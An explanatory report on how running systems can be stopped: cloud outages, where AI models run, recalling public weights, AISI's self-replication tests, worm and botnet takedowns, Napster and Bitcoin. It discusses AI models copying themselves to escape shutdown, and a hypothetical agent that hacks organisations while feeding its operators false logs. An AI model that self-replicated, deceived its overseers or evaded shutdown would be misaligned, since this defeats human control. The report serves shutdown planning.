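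A shutdown may only require making a service unreachable. For example, withdrawing a fraudulent website's DNS entry stops it from taking payments for as long as the entry stays withdrawn, but other people may be able to undo this. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that a change at Cloudflare withdrew the internet routes of customers who had brought their own IP addresses. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (CRN, 2026) reports that about 1,100 address ranges were withdrawn and that the outage lasted just over six hours. Some customers restored their own service sooner through Cloudflare's control panel.

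### A power cut in one London zone

On 20 October 2026, one of Google's three London zones lost power after a cable fault outside the building, and its backup generators failed to start. Unlike the Facebook outage, this one ended the processes. Google Cloud (2026) published a detailed report, which is unusually useful because it describes how replicated and unreplicated versions of the same services fared:

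| Service | Copies in one zone only | Copies in several zones |
|---|---|---|
| Bigtable (database) | Unavailable while the zone was down and recovering | Switched to the other zones automatically |
| Memorystore (fast temporary storage) | Fully unavailable | Switched over, or ran with copies missing |
| Cloud SQL (database) | Unavailable | Some switched at once; most of the rest recovered within about two hours |

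Replication therefore worked, with exceptions. Work from the lost zone moved to the other two and used up their spare capacity, and some control software in the healthy zones kept waiting for responses from the lost one. Looker, Google's data-reporting service, lost contact with its databases, and about 45% of Looker's copies in the region stopped responding.

The most telling failure was in Apigee X, a service that manages requests between companies' programs. Its datastore keeps three copies of its data and needs a majority of them to work. Google intended each copy to be in a different zone, but a scheduling error had put two of the London copies in the zone that lost power. The loss of a single building therefore left only one copy, which could not form a majority. The affected customers received errors for more than seven hours, even though a working machine still held their data.

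The machines in the zone were without power for about 80 minutes. Power returned to the data halls at 8:20 in the morning, and by 8:40 Google's cluster managers had begun rescheduling jobs. These are the same kind of controllers that replace a deleted pod, and they began restoring the declared numbers because nobody had changed them. Recovery took several more hours, mainly because disks that had suddenly lost power needed checking, and engineers held back other services until the storage was safe. The disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes in total. Anyone who cut the power to keep such a site off would have to prevent this restart, either by keeping the power off or by changing what the control plane was supposed to run.

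The outage also affected people who had never heard of the zone. CityNews reports disruption at Lloyds, in court video systems and at Revolut, whose card payments failed across Europe.

### Fires and drone strikes

Fires and explosions can destroy stored copies as well as stop running processes. On 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire in a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were preparing to move them. Officials said the fire had destroyed 96 of the government's computer systems and that staff had shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat. Officials later raised the number of affected systems to 709. Most had backups elsewhere, and the government restored them over the following weeks.

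G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' working files, had no backup at another site, so the fire destroyed the only complete copy. Officials said its 858 terabytes had been too much to back up. Some agencies lost far more than others, because the Ministry of Personnel Management had told its staff to keep all their work on G-Drive, while other officials still had files on their own computers. Many final reports also survived in a separate system for official documents.

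The government could reinstall G-Drive's software as easily as any other and build a new file store, but it could not restore the files the fire had erased.

War has also damaged cloud sites. According to CRN, in March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, a strike hit AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates and caused a fire, and another strike nearby took its Bahrain region offline. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 23 March. AWS urged customers in the Middle East to back up their data or move their work to other regions. A customer with copies in the Emirates and Bahrain had followed the usual advice to use two regions, but the same war affected both, while a copy in Europe would have been out of range.

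A fire in Delhi in June 2026 had much milder effects. It broke out at another company's data centre, where Google kept networking equipment but did no computing. The equipment lost power in an emergency shutdown, and Google rerouted the traffic. Customers in and around Delhi, Mumbai and Chennai had slower connections at times and may have lost some data in transit, but Google's services kept running. Service returned to normal on 26 June.

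### Turning a shared part off on purpose

None of the five large outages was a deliberate shutdown. After several failures in November 2026, including Microsoft's, some people suspected Russia, Iran or rogue AI agents. ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages* quotes the research firm Forrester's conclusion that these were "ordinary failures inside extraordinarily complex systems". In each case, the operator wanted the service back and had engineers working on it within minutes or hours. The length of an outage therefore measures how long the repair took, and is weak evidence of how long the service could have stayed off.

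How long a shutdown lasts therefore depends largely on who controls the shared part. If the editor's owner empties its DNS entry or sets its declared number to zero, no repair team will undo the change, and the shutdown can last for years. If an outsider does the same against the owner's wishes, the outages suggest the effect will last between an hour and a day.

The reports describe two small, deliberate stops. When Google's engineers added the faulty feature to Service Control, they included what the report calls a "red-button" for turning that part of the program off. After the crashes began in June 2025, they found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready after about 25 and had applied it everywhere within 40. AWS went further after its own outage and disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. Each company stopped its software everywhere it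 ran without cutting power to any machine. AWS also showed that it could keep its programs off, which an accidental outage cannot show. But these programs had one owner with complete records of where they ran, and no users who would try to restart them.

The failure of a shared part also stops only the systems that depend on it. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the outage crippled the messaging service Signal for hours because Signal relied on AWS. The outage could not have stopped a copy of the same software running on someone's own machine at home.

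When engineers fix the weaknesses that caused an outage, they sometimes also remove the easiest ways to stop a system. Google plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through even if a check breaks, and to spread new policies gradually, so that a bad one can't reach every region in seconds. Both changes make accidents less likely to stop Google's services, but they also mean that breaking Service Control would no longer stop them and that an urgent order sent as a policy would take longer to arrive. A lease on permission to run fails closed, so the system stops if the lease can't be renewed. A company that wants both reliable service and a dependable way to shut it down has to decide, for each shared part, whether the service should keep running or stop when that part fails.

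## Where AI models run and what another copy needs

Companies serve AI models with the same load balancers, replicas and automatic restarting as other online services. A replica of the document editor fits on one ordinary machine, but a working copy of a large AI model may need eight or more specialised chips. Anyone who wants to start the model again elsewhere needs both the weights and hardware to run them, so people trying to keep it stopped can try to block access to either.

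### One working copy on many chips

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it passes numbers through many layers, each of which multiplies them by some of the model's weights. The chips that do this work, called accelerators, have their own fast memory, and a model runs at a useful speed only if its weights are in that memory. When the weights are too big for one accelerator's memory, engineers divide them among several accelerators.

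ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a hardware guide to a model from the French company Mistral, describes a layout of sixteen accelerators in two groups of eight. The first group holds the model's earlier layers and the second holds the later ones. Within a group, each accelerator holds a slice of every layer, and the eight must combine their results before the next layer can start. If one accelerator fails, that copy of the model stops working until an operator or the control plane replaces the failed accelerator.

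The need to exchange results limits where a large model can run. Suppose those slices were spread over home computers, each exchange took 50 milliseconds over the internet, and each token needed 100 exchanges. The exchanges alone would take five seconds per token. Engineers can divide a model in ways that need fewer exchanges, so a botnet could host a large model, but the model would run very slowly.

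Anthropic's Claude models are too large for a single chip, so the company splits each copy across "tens of chips or more", according to its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). At the time, millions of people used Claude through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, and it ran on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Fortune (April 2026) quoted Anthropic as expecting significant new capacity from both Amazon and Google.

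The bugs described in the postmortem show how differently the same model can behave depending on where it runs. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong group of servers. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% of those on Bedrock. Another bug affected only the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own service. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, which reached the company's own service and Vertex AI by 16 September and Bedrock by 18 September.

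Those two weeks are a poor guide to how long an emergency stop would take. Engineers release a fix gradually because it could introduce a new fault that makes the answers worse, which is not a risk with a stop order. Still, anyone stopping Claude would have had to stop it at three outlets, and an outage at one cloud company would not have stopped the copies at the other.

*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a Second Thoughts essay from when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, lists systems that someone would have had to turn off to stop GPT-4. They include ChatGPT, several services for programmers, and Microsoft's versions of those services, perhaps dozens of systems in all. OpenAI and Microsoft probably also had uncatalogued experimental copies. The essay's numbers are guesses, but the concern about missing a copy is reasonable, and a complete inventory would address it.

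### How much memory Mistral Large 4 needs

Mistral Large 4, for example, has 1.05 trillion parameters, also called weights (Mistral, 2026). If each weight takes one byte, they occupy 1,050 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. Seven H200s hold 987 gigabytes and eight hold 1,128, so the weights alone need eight.

That leaves 78 gigabytes for everything else, chiefly the data a model stores for each token of the conversations it is handling. ApX estimates this at 352 kilobytes per token for Mistral Large 3. If Large 4 needs as much, 78 gigabytes would cover about 220,000 tokens, shared among everyone using that copy, although Mistral allows a million tokens in a single request. ApX also counts only 90% of an accelerator's memory as usable, which would leave eight H200s with 1,015 gigabytes, too little even for the weights. Eight is therefore a minimum, and a practical host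 would use more accelerators, newer ones with more memory, or a compressed version of the model.

Compression means storing each weight less precisely. Large 3, with 675 billion weights, needs sixteen H200s at two bytes per weight in ApX's estimate, but Mistral has a one-byte version that runs on a single machine with eight. For Large 4, Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives the sizes of several compressed versions:

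| Model and storage | Size of the weights | Where they fit |
|---|---|---|
| Large 4, one byte per weight | About 1,050 GB | Eight H200s, with little room to spare |
| Large 4, 4 bits per weight | About 610 GB | Four newer NVIDIA accelerators (B200 or B300) |
| Large 4, 2 bits per weight | 302 to 378 GB | A desktop computer with 512 GB of memory |
| Large 4, 1 bit per weight | 233 GB | The same desktop computer |
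| A model with 8 billion weights, one byte each | 8 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |

The desktop computer is expensive, and Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much ability Large 4 loses at one or two bits. The model in the last row is one of three small models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion weights, that Mistral released alongside Large 3. An owner can run it on a laptop with no network connection, and nobody else could tell it was running, let alone stop it. But it is much less capable than Large 4.

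Storing a model is far easier than running it, so many more people can keep a copy of Large 4 than can use one. The model's 1,050 gigabytes fit on a two-terabyte portable disk, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in about two hours and twenty minutes.

### Why running a model takes less than training it

For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition with every weight it uses. Large 4 uses only some of its weights at a time. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that it contains 128 specialised sub-networks, of which four, plus one that is always active, work on each step. About 52 billion weights are active, so producing a token takes some 104 billion operations, and a 1,000-token answer takes about 10^14. (All the weights must still be in memory, because the next token may need different sub-networks.)

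Training takes about three times as many operations per token, since the model also has to work out how each weight should change, and it goes through an enormous amount of text. Suppose Mistral trained Large 4 on 20 trillion tokens, a figure chosen for illustration. The training would take

6 × (52 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations,

or as many as 60 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A popular service may eventually produce that many answers and use more computing than the training did. But someone who wants to run one copy needs only enough accelerators for that copy.

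Gerke reports in *Large 4* that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 accelerators. At eight accelerators per copy, the same number could run 475 copies. A machine with eight H200s draws around 10 kilowatts at full load, about as much as four electric ovens, and fits in a rack in an ordinary server room. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites that could run an advanced model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. A government that knows of every training site may therefore still not know where a model is running.

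A shortage of accelerators somewhat reduces the number of possible hosts. In the statement Fortune quoted, Anthropic called computing capacity an industry-wide constraint. The shortage matters a great deal to a company with millions of users, but much less to somebody who wants to rent eight accelerators for a week.

### Who can stop a model

Who can stop a model depends mostly on who has its weights. If only the developer and the cloud companies working for it have them, the developer can order every authorised copy to stop. The cloud companies own many of the machines and can also stop the copies on them. Developers suspended several models of this kind in 2026.

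A developer can also license a model to run on other companies' machines. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it as an agent in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm notices nothing. The licence covers what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the altered model or the machines. The developer can complain, cancel the contract or go to court, but only the firm and the data centre's operator can stop the agent. A different contract could have required the firm to use software that needs the developer's regular permission to run.

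Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 through its own service on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. According to news.at, the weights have been on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, since 29 October. Until then, Mistral could have withdrawn the model by closing its service, but now anyone with the files and the hardware can run it.

| Who has the weights | Who can stop a running copy | What the developer can do alone |
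|---|---|---|
| The developer and its cloud companies | The developer, or the cloud company that owns the machines | Stop every authorised copy |
| Companies with a licence | The company running the copy, or the owner of its machines | Cancel the licence and stop sending updates |
| The public | Whoever runs the copy, or the owner of its machines | Stop its own service and remove its own download page |

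Copies of a model with public weights are hard to find when people run them privately and tell no one, but commercial hosts are easy to identify. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* lists Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Together AI among the companies offering Large 3. Each company knows which of its machines run the model and could stop serving it within hours. The licence for Mistral's Large 4 requires anyone who offers the model as a service to get a separate commercial licence from Mistral, which gives the company a legal claim against unlicensed hosts.

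A copy of a model may also lack the original service's safeguards. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Mistral's warning that the protections in its own service do not come with the downloaded weights. A company that hosts Large 4 must provide its own. If a safeguard includes a way to stop the model when it misbehaves, a private host can leave it out.

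How much this matters depends on how far public models are behind the best private ones. The evidence for Large 4 is mixed and comes largely from Mistral's own tests. iXBT reports that Large 4 lost only to Claude Opus 5.5, released a month earlier by Anthropic, in blind comparisons of programming work. Gerke, writing about the October preview, found that stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic were well ahead on two other programming tests, and that Mistral had published no direct comparison with them. Lautier ranks Large 4 fifth among models with public weights on a general index of ability. Developers can still withdraw the strongest models of late 2026, but no one can withdraw the public models that are not far behind them.

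### Withdrawing weights that people have already downloaded

When a developer deletes a model from Hugging Face, the site stops distributing it, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can put them online again. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers withdrew a model called WizardLM-2 soon after publishing it because they had forgotten to test it for offensive output. People who had downloaded it uploaded it again, and it remained easy to find.

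The number of downloads doesn't measure how many copies exist. A company may download the same model a thousand times as it sets up new machines and later delete every copy, and a person who downloads it once may pass it to a hundred others. Even if a developer knew everyone who had a copy, it would have to rely on each of them to delete it. As with a stop order broadcast to thousands of machines, even a small failure rate would probably leave some copies.

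A website can recognise an exact copy of a file by computing a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. But people constantly compress public models or train them further for legitimate reasons, and each altered version has a new hash. The one-bit and two-bit versions of Large 4 came from Unsloth, a company that compresses other developers' models. A recall would have to cover these versions too.

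*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* focuses mainly on control over AI chips, but it says limits on access to models are also essential to most of the plans it compares for halting dangerous AI, because a model may be impossible to control once it has spread. It finds no technical obstacle to limiting public releases or to offering a model only as a service. It also discusses models that can run only on specific hardware, which would make stolen or downloaded weights useless to most people. Such models would bring back some of what Hinton called mortal computation, but the paper puts them in its lowest category of readiness, for ideas that don't yet have a working prototype.

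Large models can still be kept from running after release, at least partly, because few people own the hardware they need. Most people with a copy of Large 4 would have to rent accelerators, and the companies that rent them out could refuse to host it. These refusals wouldn't stop people from running the model on private machines or in uncooperative countries, and a hosting company would have to recognise the model to refuse it. Refusals would also become less effective as ordinary computers gain memory and compression improves.

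### Tests of whether a model could copy itself

So far, people have decided where each copy runs. An AI model that could find a machine, move its weights there and run them without help would be much harder to keep shut down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures some of the abilities a model would need to do this. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

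The tests, called RepliBench, cover separate tasks, such as obtaining computing power. The models attempt them in a sealed environment that, where possible, imitates outside services such as cloud companies and payment processors. As AISI explains, a model that fails the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that passes them all might still fail to complete the whole process.

The gap between the two could be large. Suppose a real attempt took five steps, and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each one. It would complete all five only about 8% of the time (0.6^5). Three tries at each step would raise that to about 72%, though in practice a failed try might alert someone.

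Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI judged models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" at replicating themselves, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. AISI also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, likewise describes the early signs of such abilities as limited to controlled experiments. But the latest results in AISI's report came from the third quarter of 2025, and scores had been rising quickly, so it would be a mistake to rely on its judgement for the models of late 2026.

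Colgan and colleagues warn that some AI agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. An agent consists of a model and a much smaller program that passes it instructions and carries out its decisions. The warning is easier to reconcile with the size of Large 4 if the two parts are in different places, because the program can run on almost anything and send its requests to a model in a data centre. If the model's developer serves it, the developer can disable every copy of the agent by closing the accounts the copies use, without finding any of the devices. If the agent uses public weights, someone has to find the machines that hold them.

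### What happens to a retired model

Developers regularly stop offering old models. In Mistral's documentation, a deprecated model is one that customers should stop building new products on, and a retired model is one that is no longer offered. Mistral retired its first Large model in June 2025, sixteen months after releasing it. It deprecated Large 3 on 31 October 2026, two days after publishing the weights of Large 4, and now directs customers to the newer model.

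Retirement ends the processes and frees the accelerators for other models, but it need not affect the stored weights. Large 3 has a permissive licence and public weights, so other companies can keep serving it indefinitely. Even when only the developer has the weights, it has little reason to delete them, because storing a terabyte costs almost nothing compared with eight accelerators. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so a retired Claude model may stay stopped for decades without being erased.

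A company can restart a preserved model by accident. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay from Twitter sixteen hours after release because users had taught it to post offensive messages. A week later, as Second Thoughts recounts, Microsoft put Tay back online by mistake during a test. Tay got stuck repeating one message several times a second, and the repeated messages appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft took it down again. A company can make this less likely by encrypting the archived weights and giving the key to people who don't run the service, so nobody can restart the model without asking them.

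## Attempts to stop worms, botnets and peer-to-peer networks

Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto built some of the first worms to make use of idle computers. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a network of more than 100 machines, many of them idle at night. Each worm ran on several machines at once. Its copies, called segments, regularly exchanged messages to show that they were still running. If one stopped sending messages, the others treated it as failed, found an idle machine and sent the program there. A Kubernetes controller replaces missing pods in much the same way, but the worm had no separate control plane, so its own segments started the replacements.

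The paper opens with a passage from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. A programmer boasts that nobody can kill his "tapeworm" while the network exists, because the surviving parts will replace any part that someone disables. The Xerox worms also replaced their lost parts, but the researchers who wrote them could still stop them.

### The Xerox stop message

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If anyone restarted one, the worm soon loaded its program onto it and crashed it again. They suspected that one copy of the worm had become corrupted, so that its start-up instructions no longer worked and it kept searching for new machines. They couldn't tell which machines were still running segments of the worm, and some machines were in locked rooms.

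The worm's designers had vaguely worried about something like this and had built in a way to stop it. A separate control program sent a message over the network telling every running worm to stop, whatever else it was doing, and they all did. This worked without a list of the infected machines because every segment of the worm contained instructions to obey the message, and those instructions had evidently not been corrupted. The message couldn't revive the machines that had crashed, so people had to restart "100 dead machines scattered around the building" by hand.

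In one test of the worm's replacement mechanism, each segment had a timer that ended it after a random interval. The worm survived because the other segments kept starting new ones. A lease, which gives a process permission to run for a limited time, avoids this problem only if the processes can't renew or replace each other without the operator's server.

Losing contact could also make a worm grow. If someone disconnected the cable between the segments of a two-segment worm, each segment replaced the other, so there were two worms when the connection was restored. The researchers added a monitoring program that could shrink or stop a worm if it grew too large. They also programmed each segment to shut down if it repeatedly had trouble receiving messages from the others. After this early period, the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more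 than a month.

### Three worms that other people had to stop

The Morris worm had no message that could shut it down. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988, and it overloaded thousands of machines on the early internet. Restarting a machine stopped the copy running on it, but other machines soon infected it again. Administrators disconnected their machines while programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the worm's code. Berkeley sent out the first fix within about twelve hours, and most sites had recovered within days.

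Disconnecting the machines also slowed efforts to stop the worm. That same night, a friend of Morris posted instructions for stopping it, but they reached few people in time because machines that should have relayed them were down. Administrators had repaired the flaws it used, so the worm didn't return. Its source code still exists on a disk at the Computer History Museum in California.

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, was much harder to clean up. Infected Windows machines checked for orders at a list of web addresses that the worm generated each day, so its creators could regain control by registering any one of them. Early versions tried 250 addresses a day. Microsoft, the organisations that manage internet addresses and several security companies formed a group that registered or blocked the addresses in advance. The worm's creators responded with a version that generated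 50,000 addresses a day, of which each machine tried 500 at random.

If the worm's creators had registered just one address each day, an infected machine would have had a 1% chance of finding it that day and a 63% chance of finding at least one within 100 days (1 − 0.99^100). Defenders therefore had to block nearly all the addresses, across more than 100 national and other top-level domains. They largely succeeded, but newer versions of the worm could also pass updates directly between machines, and its creators used this route in April 2009.

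Defenders cut off machines infected with the Conficker worm from its creators but didn't remove the worm. Six years later, in 2015, Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found that nearly a million machines were still infected. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

Registering one web address was enough to stop the WannaCry worm, which began encrypting files on hospital and company computers and demanding payment on 12 May 2017. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the unregistered address in the worm's code and registered it that afternoon for about ten dollars, intending to track infections. He didn't know that each copy of the worm tried to contact the address when it started, and stopped if it received an answer. The check was probably meant to detect whether the worm was running on a researcher's test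 machine.

WannaCry stopped only if it received a response from a particular domain, unlike a machine with a lease, which stops when the lease is not renewed. The domain therefore had to stay online, and attackers flooded it with traffic in an apparent attempt to revive the worm. In late 2018, it was still receiving connections from more than 600,000 IP addresses a week. Registering the domain did not recover files that were already encrypted or protect machines whose networks prevented them from reaching it. Within days, other people had altered copies of the worm so that a response from the domain no longer stopped them.

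### Using a botnet's own messages against it

Criminals usually control a botnet through command servers, which the infected machines contact for orders. Seizing those servers leaves the malware running but stops the criminals from controlling it. To avoid this, the operators of GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole bank passwords, made their machines pass orders directly to each other. Each machine kept a list of others it could contact, known as its peers. As a fallback, the malware also generated 1,000 web addresses a week for the machines to contact.

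In 2014, the FBI, foreign police and several security companies spent a few days attacking both routes the criminals used to control the infected machines. They replaced the entries in the machines' peer lists with addresses of their own servers, and a US court order let them redirect the fallback addresses. The criminals lost control, but about six weeks later the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31%. By then, someone had released a new version that lacked the peer-to-peer part and had to infect machines from scratch.

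Emotet was a botnet that installed other criminals' malware on the machines it infected. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over its several hundred command servers and used them to send infected machines a new version of the program, which removed itself on 25 April. But in November 2021, another botnet, TrickBot, began installing fresh copies of Emotet on machines it controlled. Somebody had kept the program, so even a thorough clean-up of the infected machines didn't stop Emotet permanently.

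PlugX, malware that Chinese hackers used to spy on governments and companies, had a built-in command to delete itself. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia found a server controlling infected machines in September 2023, and that French police had taken control of the infrastructure by July 2024. The FBI tested the deletion command and found that it didn't disturb the machines' legitimate functions, according to the US Justice Department. A court then issued the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department says the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks.

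Investigators sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 IP addresses in ten other countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. A machine can run such a command almost at once, so most of the sixteen months between the discovery and the last warrant went to investigating, testing and getting permission to change other people's computers. This version spread through USB sticks, and the command couldn't reach sticks that were unplugged or machines that were offline.

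### Takedowns in 2026

The largest takedown of 2026 by reported number of devices did not require tampering with the malware. The Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC (2026), reports that 200 servers, all in the Netherlands, controlled at least 17 million infected computers, phones and other devices. Police seized some of the servers as evidence, and their hosting company took the botnet offline. NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026) identifies it as an Asocks botnet and dates the announcement to 28 May. NCSC mentions no clean-up of the devices, so most of them presumably still had the malware afterwards.

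Sality was far smaller by the time investigators disrupted it on 31 August, but it had no central command servers to seize. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), an account by the security company that carried out the technical work, the disruption had these steps:

1. Investigators ran servers that answered like infected machines. Sality had no way to check who was a genuine member, so its machines accepted them.
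2. Every 40 minutes, each infected machine checked whether the peers on its list still responded. The investigators manipulated this check to remove the genuine peers.
3. They put their own servers in the empty places, starting with the well-connected machines that passed messages to the rest.
4. Most infected machines were behind firewalls and couldn't be contacted from outside. When one of these contacted an investigator's server during its routine checks, it lost its list too.

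Sality's designers could not fix the weakness because the program spread by attaching itself to other programs' files, and a new version would have had to compete with the old one for those files. Its method of communication had therefore stayed the same for 20 years. CrowdStrike warns that malware already on the machines remains active. This may include a program that redirects cryptocurrency payments, which can keep stealing without further orders. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* adds that authorities seized web addresses linked to Sality and that a non-profit group, the Shadowserver Foundation, was notifying victims through their internet providers.

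Published figures for Sality's size differ widely. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, gives more than 11 million infected devices. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) attributes 11 million IP addresses to it over its lifetime and up to a million infected machines at its peak. CrowdStrike puts the number of machines within the operator's reach at just over 15,000. Counting addresses can overstate the number of machines, because a laptop that gets a new address every day would appear 365 times in a year's count. If the peak figure and CrowdStrike's figure count the same thing, Sality had already lost over 98% of its machines before the takedown, presumably mostly because people replaced or cleaned old computers.

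| Case | Machines | How people stopped it | Time | What remained | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000, a rough estimate | Disconnection, restarts, software fixes | Days | Stored copies | No |
| Conficker, 2009 | Roughly 10 million | Blocked the addresses it used for orders | About three months to organise | Nearly a million infected machines in 2015 | No, its authors abandoned it |
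| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million | Replaced peer lists, redirected addresses | Days, after long preparation | Most of the infected machines | New version in about six weeks |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 | Registered one web address | Hours | Encrypted files, inactive copies | Altered versions within days |
| Emotet, 2021 | 1.6 million over about ten months | Took over servers, sent a self-removing version | Three months from takeover to removal | The criminals' own copy | After ten months |
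| PlugX, 2025 | 4,258 in the US, 5,539 addresses elsewhere | Sent its own deletion command | Sixteen months | Offline machines, USB sticks, other versions | Other versions stayed in use |
| Asocks, May 2026 | At least 17 million | Hosting company took 200 servers offline | Not published | Malware on the devices | Too early to tell |
| Sality, August 2026 | Over 15,000 | Replaced peer lists | Work since 2017, main action in one day | Malware already installed | Too early to tell |

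In most of these cases, many machines were still running the malware after the operation. Investigators cut off the criminals' control of the machines, which is often enough because a botnet can't attack a new target without orders. But a program that does harm without further orders, such as the payment-stealing program on Sality machines, has to be removed from each machine.

Other botnets returned quickly in 2026. In March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf, that had together infected more than three million devices (Krebs on Security, 2026). The Justice Department thanked some twenty companies and other organisations for their help. Bitsight tracked Aisuru from February to June and found that the March action had significantly disrupted it, but that its operators had adapted (*Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?*,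 2026). Aisuru had also gone quiet in September 2024, after researchers exposed it, and reappeared in a new form the following month (APNIC, *Botnets never die*, 2025).

Months after police seized Kimwolf's servers and an alleged operator was arrested, a new version of the botnet was collecting its orders from the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger with copies on thousands of machines, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. Police can't seize the ledger, so they would have to use another method, such as blocking infected devices from reading it.

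After police acted in June against StealC, a program that steals passwords, its operators adapted and restarted their servers, Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame* (2026) reports. At the end of October, police closed one hosting company that a major part of the rebuilt network had relied on. In November they took down 102 StealC servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026).

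### Napster and the networks that followed

Unlike a botnet, whose operators hide from the police, Napster was run openly by a company with an office in California. From 1999, it let people copy music from each other's computers. The songs stayed on the users' machines, while the company's servers kept an index of who had which song. Record companies sued in December 1999, and after a federal court ordered Napster to block copyrighted music, the company took the service down in July 2001. About 26 million people had been using it in February 2001. They still had the program and their songs, but without the index they couldn't find each other.

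Gnutella needed no index. Nullsoft, a company owned by AOL, released it in March 2000, and AOL withdrew it the next day. Thousands of people had already downloaded it, and programmers worked out how it communicated and wrote compatible programs. A user's computer sent each search to a few neighbours, which passed it to their own neighbours, up to a set number of steps. If every machine has d neighbours and no two paths meet, a search that travels h steps reaches

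N = d × [1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + ... + (d − 1)^(h−1)]

machines. With four neighbours and seven steps, N = 4,372. Switching off any one of them removes that machine's songs and perhaps some paths through it, but the rest of the network keeps working.

Courts could still act against the companies that distributed the programs. In October 2010, after four years of litigation, a US court ordered LimeWire, the most popular Gnutella program, to disable searching and file sharing. People soon circulated an altered version, and older versions kept working. Even so, the market research firm NPD found that the share of American internet users getting music from peer-to-peer networks fell from 16% in late 2007 to 9% in late 2010. The order doesn't explain the whole decline, because some of it came earlier and legal music services were growing over the same years.

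Whether the Napster order worked depends on whether the system means Napster itself or music sharing in general. The order ended Napster in its original form, but it didn't stop people from sharing music. It also gave programmers a reason to build networks without a central index. Gnutella survived the loss of the company that sold its best-known program, but with fewer users, because many people won't look for a replacement when an easy-to-use program disappears.

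### Bitcoin after China's mining ban

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose ledger is copied on thousands of computers around the world. Miners compete to add the next batch of payments, called a block, by making huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. In early 2021, a little under half of the world's mining computers were in China. Between May and July, Chinese authorities closed mining sites in one province after another.

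The network's computing power fell by about half, from around 180 quintillion guesses a second in mid-May to under 90 quintillion in early July. (These are estimates from how fast blocks appeared, since nobody can count the machines directly.) Bitcoin aims to add a block every ten minutes, so with fewer miners guessing, blocks came more slowly. The program corrects for this after every 2,016 blocks, which should take 14 days:

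new difficulty = old difficulty × 14 / (days the last 2,016 blocks took)

In the period ending on 3 July, the blocks took about 19.4 days, or nearly 14 minutes each, so the difficulty fell by 28%, the largest reduction in Bitcoin's history. Payments had been slower for a few weeks, but they never stopped. By December, computing power was back to its May level. Some miners had shipped their machines to countries such as the United States and Kazakhstan, and others had bought new ones. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China was again doing about a fifth of the world's mining by September, apparently in secret.

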